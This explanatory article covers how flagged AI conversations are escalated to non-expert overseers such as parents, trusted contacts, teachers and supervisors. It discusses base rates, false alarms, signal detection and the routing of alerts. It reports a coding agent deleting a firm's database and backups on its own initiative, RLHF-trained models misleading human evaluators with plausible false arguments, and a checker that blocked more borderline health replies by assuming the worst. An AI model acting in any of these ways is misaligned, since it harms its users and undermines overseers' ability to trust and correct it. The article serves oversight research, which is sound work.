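# Escalating AI conversations to non-expert human overseers without overwhelming them

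## How an AI conversation comes to a person's attention

In AI oversight, escalation means passing a conversation from the software that flags it to a person who should act on it. Chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks, such as writing code) hold far more conversations than people could read, and very few need anyone's attention. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. It warned that these were early figures and might change significantly. NPR, in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), calculated from these figures that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

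Software therefore does the first sorting. It often sends its alerts about AI conversations to a lay overseer, meaning a recipient with no professional training in AI or in the danger in question. A parent is the obvious example, but a friend, teacher or office supervisor can be one too.

When someone has a conversation with an AI system, software scans it and sets a flag, a mark that a message or the whole conversation may need attention. In some systems, a trained reviewer, whom the company pays or specially prepares for the work, then checks the flag. If the reviewer agrees with the flag, or if there is no reviewer, the system delivers it to a person as an alert. The recipient has to judge what the alert means and then act on it, for example by ringing a friend, talking to a pupil or stopping a program.

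Some escalation chains branch before they reach a lay overseer, as in OpenAI's procedure for threats of violence. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's detection tools range from simple blocklists to reasoning models. Trained staff review whatever these tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. It notifies parents only in rare cases.

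### Concerns about the user and concerns about the AI

A conversation may need attention because of the user. The standard case is a teenager who hints to a chatbot about hurting themselves, and most alert systems that companies have built for families cover this case.

A conversation may also need attention because of what the AI did. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had been doing a routine task when it chose "entirely on its own initiative" to fix a problem by deleting the database (Euronews, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026). The agent also deleted the backups, and an outage of about 30 hours followed (OECD incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS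 Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). A worried friend can usually still help an hour later, but no supervisor can read an alert and react within nine seconds, so for actions like this the escalation chain has to stop the agent first and ask the person afterwards.

Both concerns can arise in the same conversation. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen for their difficulty, and scored the October 2025 version as behaving as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. Because the cases were chosen this way, the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. But in the other 9%, a user at risk would have received a poor reply, and an alert that covered only the user's risk would omit the problem with the reply.

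### Trusted Contact, step by step

The clearest published example of the whole process is Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults that OpenAI began rolling out on 7 May 2026. It extends an arrangement that already existed for the parents of teenagers.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that users set up before any crisis. In the settings, the user names one other adult, who gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature does nothing until that person accepts, so both people have consented before the software reports anything. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

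After that, automated systems look for talk of suicide or self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. OpenAI referred to self-harm at launch and to suicide in its later help pages, and it is unclear whether the detection changed along with the wording. When the systems flag a conversation, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person directly, and suggests a few ways to begin. OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that no human reviewer will see the conversation, and the contact will not be notified, unless the user has received this notice.

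A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. OpenAI says it aims to finish this review in under an hour, but it published no actual review times alongside that target. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. The message gives the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and links to advice. It doesn't include a transcript or details of the chat.

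The friend or relative who reads that message is the lay overseer. In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI says it hopes the contact will check in, listen, and help the person find more support. It advises choosing a private moment, asking open questions, and asking directly about suicide if the contact is worried about it. The contact should call the emergency services if the person cannot stay safe or has a plan. If the person does not answer, the contact should try another way of reaching them or turn to another trusted person. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not counsellors or crisis responders and are not solely responsible for anyone's safety.

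This seemingly modest role includes at least one hard decision. When the person refuses to talk, the guidance asks the contact to respect the refusal if they believe the person can stay safe for now, and to call for help if they believe otherwise. The contact has to decide from what they know of their friend, because the AI conversation stays private.

The process can also fail before the software scans any messages, if the user has not named a contact. NPR's reporter, a ChatGPT user, had never seen Trusted Contact mentioned, and neither had her editor. A colleague who opened a new account did not see it mentioned either, and when she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations. An OpenAI spokesperson described "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Suicide prevention experts varied in their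 enthusiasm. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, had heard people in its focus groups ask for an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who already see themselves as a burden to name someone. If Lockman is right, some of the people at highest risk will have no contact for the software to alert.

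### The other lay overseers

Parents are the largest group for whom companies have built alerts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a system in which a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent cannot read the conversations, but gets a notification if trained reviewers see signs of acute distress, or if OpenAI bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Klein reported in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) that when researchers tested the system, these notices did not reach parents in good time. Meta has a similar arrangement for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), a dedicated AI system flags chats with its assistant, and a person checks every flagged chat before an alert goes out, at least while Meta is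 still improving the detection.

In schools, the overseers are teachers, counsellors and principals. Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Most of this is essays and messages, but Fortune (2025) reported that in Vancouver, Washington, it also included role-play with AI chatbots. Staff there often received the programs' alerts on their phones late at night, according to The Hechinger Report. In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey covered by K-12 Dive, only 11% of teachers said they had been trained in how to respond when a pupil's use of AI might be harming them.

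Volunteer moderators are in a similar position. They look after online communities in their spare time, and some of those communities now include a chatbot.

Some overseers are employees who supervise a company's AI agents, often in addition to their previous job. The alerts they receive usually concern the AI's own conduct. Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant described to TechTarget a set-up in which one agent checks another's work and calls in a human when a transaction falls outside what the agent is supposed to handle. That human may not be able to do much. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who oversee agents need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before the damage is done. They say companies tend to provide the last of these, in the form of a pause button, and neglect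 the others. Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where oversight was hard even for people who knew the work the agents were doing, and it would presumably be harder for a shift supervisor with a queue of customers.

These people have little time and other duties, and most have no training. But many of them know things about the people involved that a reviewer at a technology company would not. A mother may know that her son is writing a crime story for English class, and a supervisor may know that a certain customer always uses furious language when asking for refunds.

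### Counting the errors

Any system that picks out conversations makes two kinds of mistake. A miss, or false negative, is a conversation that should have reached a person but didn't. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag or an alert on a conversation that needed no attention. To see how the two relate, suppose that 10 out of 1,000 conversations need attention, and that the software correctly classifies nine out of ten of those that do and nine out of ten of those that don't.

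| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs attention | 9 | 1 (miss) | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 (false alarms) | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that need attention, in this case 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, which engineers often call recall, is the share of conversations needing attention that the software flags, which is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the software does not flag, which is 891 out of 990, or 90%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that need attention, which is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

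If harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 and software correctly classifies 90% of each, eleven in twelve of its flags will be wrong. The 10% of harmless conversations it flags by mistake far outnumber the 90% of harmful ones it catches. OpenAI makes the same point with a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

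Real base rates can be much lower than 1%. At OpenAI's estimate for messages, 0.05%, a million messages would contain 500 that matter. The same imaginary software would flag 450 of them along with 99,950 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. That is too many false alarms to send to parents. The main reason to have trained reviewers check the flags first is that the alerts can then be far more precise than the flags. But reviewers take time and can dismiss a real case, and under Trusted Contact, a user whose conversation was flagged by mistake has already seen a notice that a friend may hear of it.

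Figures from actual use are scarce because the companies that sell school monitoring software do not publish their rates of false alerts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of one district's records, covering more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle, one of these companies, reported to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the incidents to be nothing, and more than 200 came from homework. The precision of the alerts was therefore a little over a third, much higher than in the table, but staff still had to deal with hundreds of false alarms. The district also credits the software with catching dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The records do not show how many threats it missed, so they cannot be used to estimate its sensitivity.

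A false alarm can harm the person it flags as well as waste a reviewer's time. Lurye also reports that a 13-year-old in Tennessee made an offensive joke in a chat with classmates, which set off her school's software. The police arrested her the same morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the product as intended and that this should have been "a teachable moment". Anyone would have wanted to review the message. The harm came from how people judged it and acted on it, under a state law that required schools to report any threat of mass violence at once.

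A system's threshold, the score at or above which it flags a conversation, largely determines how many people in danger it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If this tradeoff were the only consideration, a designer could decide how many false alarms are acceptable to rescue one person, and would usually set the threshold low because a life matters more than a parent's annoyance. OpenAI took roughly this view in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), accepting that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger because it thought that was better than staying silent.

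Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, especially false ones, so false alarms can cause people to miss real alerts. In the example of 1,000 conversations, the lower threshold in the table gives 108 flags, 9 of them correct. A higher threshold might give 26 flags, 6 of them correct. The lower threshold seems to reach three more people, but raises 79 more false alarms. If every flag goes straight to a lay overseer, that person might respond to all six real alerts among the 26 but, worn down by 108 flags, overlook three of the nine real ones. Six people would then get help at either threshold. If the overseer overlooked four, the lower threshold would help one fewer person than the higher one.

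When Meta announced alerts about teenagers' Instagram searches in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), it wanted to avoid needless notifications because too many could make them "less useful overall". But its alerts about conversations with Meta AI, which followed a few months later in July, go to the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The manual check should remove the obvious mistakes, and the parent has to judge the doubtful cases.

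## What non-expert overseers can and cannot judge

A person who receives an alert may face three questions. Suppose a father learns that his sixteen-year-old daughter has been asking a chatbot about overdoses. He has to work out why she is asking, since she might be writing a story, worrying about a friend or thinking of harming herself. If there is a real danger, he has to judge how serious it is and whether it can wait until she gets home from school. Someone also has to judge whether the chatbot behaved properly, since it may have pointed her to a helpline or given her the information she asked for.

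The father probably knows more than any reviewer about what his daughter is doing, but he is unlikely to know how to grade suicide risk or what a company has trained its chatbot to say about overdoses. If the alert offered him only the buttons "concerning" and "fine", his answer would mix judgements about all three, and readers couldn't tell which he had made.

### Skill and caution

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI output for errors and unfairness. Psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out a real signal from background noise. It treats how well an overseer can tell real problems from harmless cases as separate from how readily they raise an alarm.

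Call H the share of real problems on which the overseer raises an alarm, and F the share of harmless cases on which they do the same. (H is the overseer's own sensitivity, and F is one minus their specificity.) The standard method converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, written z, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

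c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well an overseer can tell real problems from harmless cases, and a d′ of zero means they cannot. The value c measures how reluctant the overseer is to raise an alarm, and a positive c means they lean toward not raising one.

An anxious mother might react to 84% of real problems and 50% of harmless cases, while a relaxed one reacts to 50% and 16%. The anxious mother catches more problems, but both are equally good at telling real problems from harmless cases (d′ = 1). If a company told her to calm down, she would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. To reduce both kinds of error, she would need better information or more practice.

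*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what an overseer needs, starting with information. The relevant cues have to reach the overseer, who has to notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at the time. A trusted contact can't see the conversation, which is the most obvious cue, and can only make up for this by calling and asking.

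Much of this research assumes overseers with expertise or training. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role usually goes to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures. The paper lists four requirements for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. A parent usually has the right intentions and a good deal of power over what happens at home, but is likely to lack some of the knowledge. How much they lack depends on the question put to them in the alert.

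### Working out what is going on

Untrained people can be quite good at predicting where a conversation is heading. The best evidence comes from arguments between people on Reddit. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) compared nine student volunteers with a language model. The students read discussions from a debating forum one comment at a time. After each comment, they either moved on to the next one or raised an alert if they expected the discussion to end in a personal attack. To score, they had to raise the alert before the attack appeared.

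Each student did a short warm-up and then two rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack. They learned after each conversation whether they had been right. Across the experiment's 84 different conversations, the students raised false alarms on 24.4% of the calm ones in the first round and 15.6% in the second. The best existing model, averaged over five training runs, raised false alarms on 36.2% of the same calm conversations.

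The students also missed many of the coming attacks, detecting 48.9% in the first round and 55.6% in the second. The model detected 76.1% on the much larger full test set. The formulas above give the students a d′ of about 0.67 in the first round and 1.15 in the second, compared with 1.11 for the model. By the second round, the students were roughly as skilled as the model but much more cautious about predicting an attack. The comparison is rough because the two sets of conversations differ and the formulas assume one decision per case, while the students could decide after every comment.

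The students raised alerts at a lower level of tension than the model did, as measured by the model's estimate of the chance of an attack (0.61 on average, against 0.72), so they weren't simply waiting for the argument to get nastier. They were better at choosing when to wait. Tension fell immediately after only 24% of their alerts, compared with 61% of the model's. They seem to have sensed when a heated moment would pass, for instance when a question that sounded hostile was a real request for clarification.

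Kim and colleagues gave the model a crude version of this ability. Whenever it was about to raise an alert, a second model wrote ten possible next replies, and the system waited if more than seven of them looked calm. On the full test set, the false alarm rate fell from 34.3% to 26.7%, but the detection rate also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70.9%.

A lay overseer could use the same judgement on an AI conversation and, unlike the students, who were judging strangers, would also know the person. A teacher who set an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* can explain a pupil's sudden interest in poison without reading further. Homework was a common source of false alarms in the Kansas school district's records, and those are the cases a teacher can clear up fastest.

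The experiment's findings apply only partly to overseeing AI conversations. Half of its conversations went wrong, whereas very few AI conversations need attention. The students could also wait for more messages at little risk, since the worst outcome was an insult on a forum. Waiting for the next message about an overdose is much riskier for a parent, who may also have only a two-line notice and no further messages to read.

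Familiarity can also mislead. A father who has heard his daughter make dark jokes for years may mistake a real warning for another joke. He may also not recognise slang that a trained reviewer sees every day. Even trained labellers often disagree with one another about the same message.

### Grading the danger

A parent who knows that the worry is real still has to decide how urgent it is. Parents can see things that software can't, such as a son who has stopped eating, and they know whether there are pills in the bathroom. But most don't know how much weight to give each observation, and they have little practice in asking about suicide without backing away from the answer. They also strongly want to believe that nothing is wrong.

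OpenAI's guidance asks trusted contacts for this kind of judgement when someone refuses to talk. Handing the decision to a clinician would bring in someone who is trained in how to ask and can arrange treatment. But clinicians trying to predict who will attempt suicide face the same low base rate as the software.

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of a low base rate. Suppose 1,000 people reach a clinician after a confirmed alert, and 50 of them would attempt suicide in the following month. If the clinician correctly identifies 80% of those 50 and correctly clears 80% of the other 950, the clinician would classify 230 people as likely to make an attempt. Of those 230, 40 would do so, or about one in six. The clinician would also clear ten people who would make an attempt.

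So the case for involving clinicians rests more on their ability to help than on their ability to predict harm. An alert probably shouldn't require a parent to make that prediction either. A parent can say whether the teenager is answering the phone, whether anyone is with them, and whether they have the means to harm themselves at hand. A crisis line can use those answers, and if the danger looks immediate, the parent can call the emergency services without first judging how serious it is.

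### Judging what the AI did

Some AI failures are obvious to anyone they affect. Jer Crane didn't need expertise in language models to see that a coding agent should not have deleted his company's database. Overseers can also spot when an agent breaks a rule they know well, for example by promising a refund that the shop doesn't give.

Customer service workers are in this position, and Alibaba let researchers observe several hundred of them. In August 2024, the company gave a randomly chosen group of workers on Taobao, its shopping site, an AI agent to supervise. The agent handled simple, standardised chats, and the workers kept handling everything else. An algorithm monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker when it detected a problem, but workers could also step in unprompted. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11,069 of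 these supervised chats with similar chats that workers without the agent handled from the start.

| How the chat reached a worker | Share of chats | Customers who came back with the same problem | Customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm found a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm found a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
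| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers did best when the AI had reached a technical limit. Those chats took about a fifth longer than if a person had handled them from the start, but customers rated them just as highly and were no more likely to come back. Results were much worse when the algorithm brought in a worker because the customer was upset. It tended to do this late in the chat, after the frustration had built up.

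The workers also seem to have put less effort into chats with upset users. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in the technical cases, and were less likely to seek information or offer solutions. Their messages were about as empathetic as in the other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers reduced their effort because they thought the chat was already lost. The pay scheme may have made this easier, since workers earned the same amount for each of these simple chats, with no bonus for quality.

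When workers stepped in before the algorithm, the damage was smaller. This is the most encouraging result for lay oversight, because it suggests that people who know the job can notice trouble early and do something useful about it. But the researchers randomised the workers, not the type of escalation. They matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but customers who became angry with the AI may still have been harder to please in any case. The workers may also have picked chats they thought they could save. The study doesn't report how many chats workers should have stepped into but didn't.

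Unexpectedly, workers who supervised an AI agent got slightly better ratings in the chats they handled entirely by themselves, apparently because they switched away from those chats less often. Across all their chats, service became a little faster and its quality did not clearly change.

### Answers that sound right

A Taobao worker knows what a proper refund looks like, but would find it much harder to judge an answer on an unfamiliar subject, especially when the AI argues for it well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make this worse. In RLHF, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model trained to imitate the ratings. The model can therefore learn to please the raters without becoming more accurate.

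The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or students. Each saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the AI's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Everyone judged output from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

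After the training, people approved of the models' output more often, but it was hardly more accurate. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. With a different source of feedback, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues call these errors false positives, but for an overseer whose job is to catch errors, they are misses. In the first reading test, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than random guessing.

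The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort. The models had become better at inventing plausible evidence and keeping a wrong argument consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

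These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates don't predict those of current systems. The mechanism still matters because a more capable model can presumably produce a more convincing wrong answer. The models misled evaluators far less often when the researchers rewarded them for being correct instead of for pleasing people, so the effect depends on what developers reward. But a parent or shift supervisor can't know how a developer trained the model, and may have less time than the evaluators had.

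Other models can help people check a model's work. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In a critique, a model lists the faults it finds in another model's work. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, and one by McAleese and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped catch bugs. They also point out that most work on such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where people need the most help. It is also unclear whether a tired parent would read a debate.

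Sometimes there is no correct answer for an expert to supply. On a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux imagined an AI that picks job applicants for interview. Its developer requires women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's. The AI picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the ratio is 75%. This result breaks the rule and should be flagged, but a manager might reasonably think that three against four is fair enough. In a case like this, the organisation has to define fairness before it asks anyone to spot unfairness.

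### Accepting or rejecting the machine's verdict

An alert also shows the overseer the software's verdict, which can affect their own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without thinking the matter through. In a survey of 230 American bank professionals reported in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34% named it as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, more than chose any other answer. The survey measured bankers' concerns, not how often reviewers show this bias.

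*Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how people respond to AI advice by looking only at cases in which they first disagree with the AI. Accepting correct advice then counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. Someone with a strong automation bias will score high on both. According to the same paper, combining the independent judgements of people and AI systems is more accurate than having the AI act as an adviser.

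An alert makes it harder for a supervisor to judge a case independently, because they already know that software has found something. But a designer can still have the supervisor assess a transaction before showing them that the AI scored it as 95% likely to be fraud.

People don't always defer to AI, however. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw an AI's verdict that something was truthful or deceptive, given with varying confidence. When a less accurate AI was very confident of deception, participants' ratings differed from its verdict by 39.5 points on average, compared with 22.6 when it was equally confident of truthfulness. With a more accurate AI, both differences were smaller, but the difference was still larger for deception (26.4 points) than for truthfulness (15.1). As the title indicates, people were often wrong to reject the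 accusation.

If this carries over to alerts, the likely error depends on what the alert concerns. A father may too readily dismiss an alert that his daughter may be in danger, or that his son has threatened a classmate, because it resembles an accusation. When an automatic check has passed an agent's work, the result is reassuring and a supervisor may accept it too readily. Nobody in the experiment was judging their own child. Doing so could make a parent more resistant to the accusation, or cause panic instead.

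### Would experts do better?

Experts should have an advantage when a judgement depends on specialised knowledge, as when a pharmacist spots a dangerous dose that a parent would miss. But experts can still miss an AI's mistakes, as programmers did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. That experiment didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so it can't show how much the programmers' experience helped.

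A newer test in *EduPanel* (2026), a paper describing an AI system that assesses teaching videos, supports the same conclusion. Researchers planted errors in assessments and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, which may mean that a mistaken remark is easier to notice than a missing one.

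Noticing an error often didn't lead to a correction. The experts had also given their own ratings, and they revised 21% of those ratings when the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% when the output was correct. The equivalent in an escalation system would be a reviewer who thinks a flag looks wrong but passes it on anyway.

Experience may even contribute to the problem. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, argues that experts learn to judge work quickly by its pattern, so they can approve an AI report that has the right structure and a professional tone without looking closer. This explanation is not an experimental result, but it fits the finding that skilled evaluators accept well-presented errors. Anyone who checks a long run of harmless cases also gradually loses attention, but that is a separate problem.

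Experts are also scarce and don't know the family, so it makes sense to divide the questions between them and lay overseers. If a company asks a lay overseer to approve something they can't assess, the approval isn't a real check. On the podcast, Laux called a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, because they absorb the blame when the technology fails.

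The table below divides the questions on this basis. The overseer has to get some of the answers in the middle column by asking the person concerned.

| What needs judging | Questions for a lay overseer | Questions to send elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What is going on | Is there an assignment, a game or a family joke that explains this? Has this person been acting differently lately? | What does this slang or coded phrase usually mean? (trained reviewer) |
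| How dangerous it is | Can you reach them now? Is anyone with them? Do they have the means of harm at hand? | How serious is the risk, and what care do they need? (crisis line or clinician; emergency services if the danger is immediate) |
| Whether the AI broke a rule or exceeded its task | Did you ask it to do this? Does it break a rule that you work with? Does the customer want a person? | What did the agent change, and can anyone undo it? (technical staff) |
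| Whether the AI's answer was correct | Does it contradict something you know at first hand? | Is the medical, legal or technical content right? (a specialist with time to check it) |
| Whether the AI's conduct was acceptable | Did the reply upset or mislead the person you know? | Did it meet the company's safety rules? Where does the organisation draw the line on fairness? (the AI company's reviewers; the organisation's management) |

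## Deciding what is escalated, and to whom

Knowing that the counsellor is the best person to judge a pupil's distress helps a school only if the alert goes to the counsellor. Someone has to decide in advance which conversations go to which person, and write it down. An escalation rule has five parts: the category of concern, its severity, a time limit, a recipient and what the recipient must do. For example, if a pupil tells an AI tutor about a plan to hurt themselves tonight, a rule might require that the counsellor get an alert within five minutes and go and find the pupil.

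The expected act is easy to leave out, but it is a good test of the rest of the rule, because an alert is worth sending only if the recipient can do something with it. A mother who learns that her son may be suicidal can go to his room, but she can't do much with an alert that a chatbot "may have violated its content policy" unless it also says what the chatbot told him. A teacher who gets an alert at midnight may only be able to call the police, so the rule should send alerts at that hour to someone else.

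### Why the rule cannot be exact

However carefully someone writes the rule, people will apply it differently. Researchers measure this by having several people label the same cases independently. Cohen's kappa (for two labellers) and Fleiss' kappa (for more than two) measure how far their agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The formula is:

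κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance.

In *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019) used 1,227 messages from an Australian mental health forum for young people. Three people had sorted the messages into four levels of urgency, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71.

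In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology rated the severity of 94 messages to chatbots. They gave exactly the same rating to 59 of them (63%). Cohen's kappa was 0.51, which implies that they would have agreed on about 24% by chance.

The two studies used different messages and scales, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.51 doesn't show that the trainees were worse at the task. Of the trainees' 35 disagreements, 30 were only one level apart. They agreed more often about the kind of problem, choosing the same one of seven categories for 81 messages (κ = 0.79). A rule will therefore probably work more consistently if it relies on the category and uses few levels of severity.

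Because of this disagreement, any accuracy figure depends on whose labels are used. Software that copied one trainee's severity labels perfectly would score 100% against that trainee and 63% against the other. Lyu and colleagues settled most of the differences by having one trainee defer to the other, then recalculated their results with the second trainee's labels. Their conclusions held, but one error rate changed by 9.8 percentage points. If a company says its new detector is three points more accurate than the old one, a buyer should ask who labelled the test cases and how often the labellers agreed.

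An article from NBCC (2025), the American certification board for counsellors, cites a review in which AI tools' "effectiveness" at identifying suicide risk ranged from 72% to 93%. A school would need to know how the reviewed studies defined a person at risk before using those numbers.

More precise wording can make software consistent without determining the right answer. Under the trainees' final rules, a message counts as a crisis if it contains any of four signals, one of which is a question about medication quantities. Read literally, the rules class a pupil's question about how many paracetamol tablets are safe for a headache as a crisis.

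Another common solution is to assume the worst when in doubt. Lyu and colleagues did this in software that checks chatbot replies, then measured how often it blocked replies to 500 borderline health questions. After they revised the rules and reworded the software's prompts to a language model, the share blocked rose from 6% to 16%. The rule changes accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks. Most of the others occurred because the model gave more answers in a form the software couldn't use, and the software then assumed the most dangerous possibility. The trainees saw these figures and chose to keep the cautious policy, although there was no evidence on whether it caught crises that a milder one would miss.

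A blocked reply is an inconvenience. Assuming the worst costs far more when the alert goes to someone who can arrest a child.

### The recipient affects the outcome

The clearest example is the 13-year-old in Tennessee who spent a night in a cell over a joke. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. A teacher who read the whole exchange might have called her in for an unpleasant conversation, but the case went to the police. Lurye reports that, according to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

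Choosing who receives an escalation is a safety decision because different recipients can take different actions. A counsellor can talk to a child and ring the family, while a police officer can also detain the child.

The school district in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, shows the same problem with mental health. Its school safety program received nearly 500 alerts from Gaggle over four years. Lurye reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The hospitalisations may have saved some of those children's lives. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Nobody can tell from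 these totals how many of the children needed to go to hospital, because the totals don't include what happened to them afterwards.

Supporters reply that early contact saves lives, and educators told Lurye that the technology had done so. Lightspeed's chief of staff said its software helps understaffed schools notice early warning signs. Jeneifer Threadcraft, a counsellor interviewed by NBCC, said software can find a suicidal message in minutes, while staff might take days.

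This is a strong argument for detecting danger quickly, but it doesn't require the police to be the first contact. A counsellor alerted within minutes is also an early contact. But many schools don't have enough clinical staff to act on the alerts, as NBCC acknowledges, and at two in the morning the police may be the only people available. A school in that position should arrange for someone else to answer before it turns the alerts on.

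### When the parent is the danger

Parents are usually the right people to tell about a child, but telling them can harm the child. If a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her, and the system sends every alert to the parent who set up the account, her father may find out that she has talked. An alert about distress can do similar damage if it reveals to a hostile parent that their son is gay.

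The rule therefore needs a second recipient outside the household, and a check on whether the conversation names the usual recipient as a cause of harm. Software can run this check first, but a trained reviewer should confirm the result because a mistake in either direction is serious. If the software wrongly excludes a parent, a suicidal child may spend the evening with a family who don't know the child is at risk.

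Adults can face the same danger from a partner. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact helps by letting the user choose the recipient, but a controlling partner could insist on being chosen. The user can change the contact later, though this helps only if they can do it without the partner finding out.

Pupils seldom have that choice. Shahar Pasch, an education lawyer in Florida, told Lurye that students who think they are chatting privately often don't realise they are under constant surveillance. A school can't let a child veto every alert, since a child in danger may want nobody to know. But it can tell pupils beforehand what the software looks for and who will be told, and let them name a staff member they would prefer to talk to. Otherwise, fear of monitoring may keep some from looking for help. NBCC warns that students may avoid searching for mental health information in case the software flags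 them.

### What the law requires

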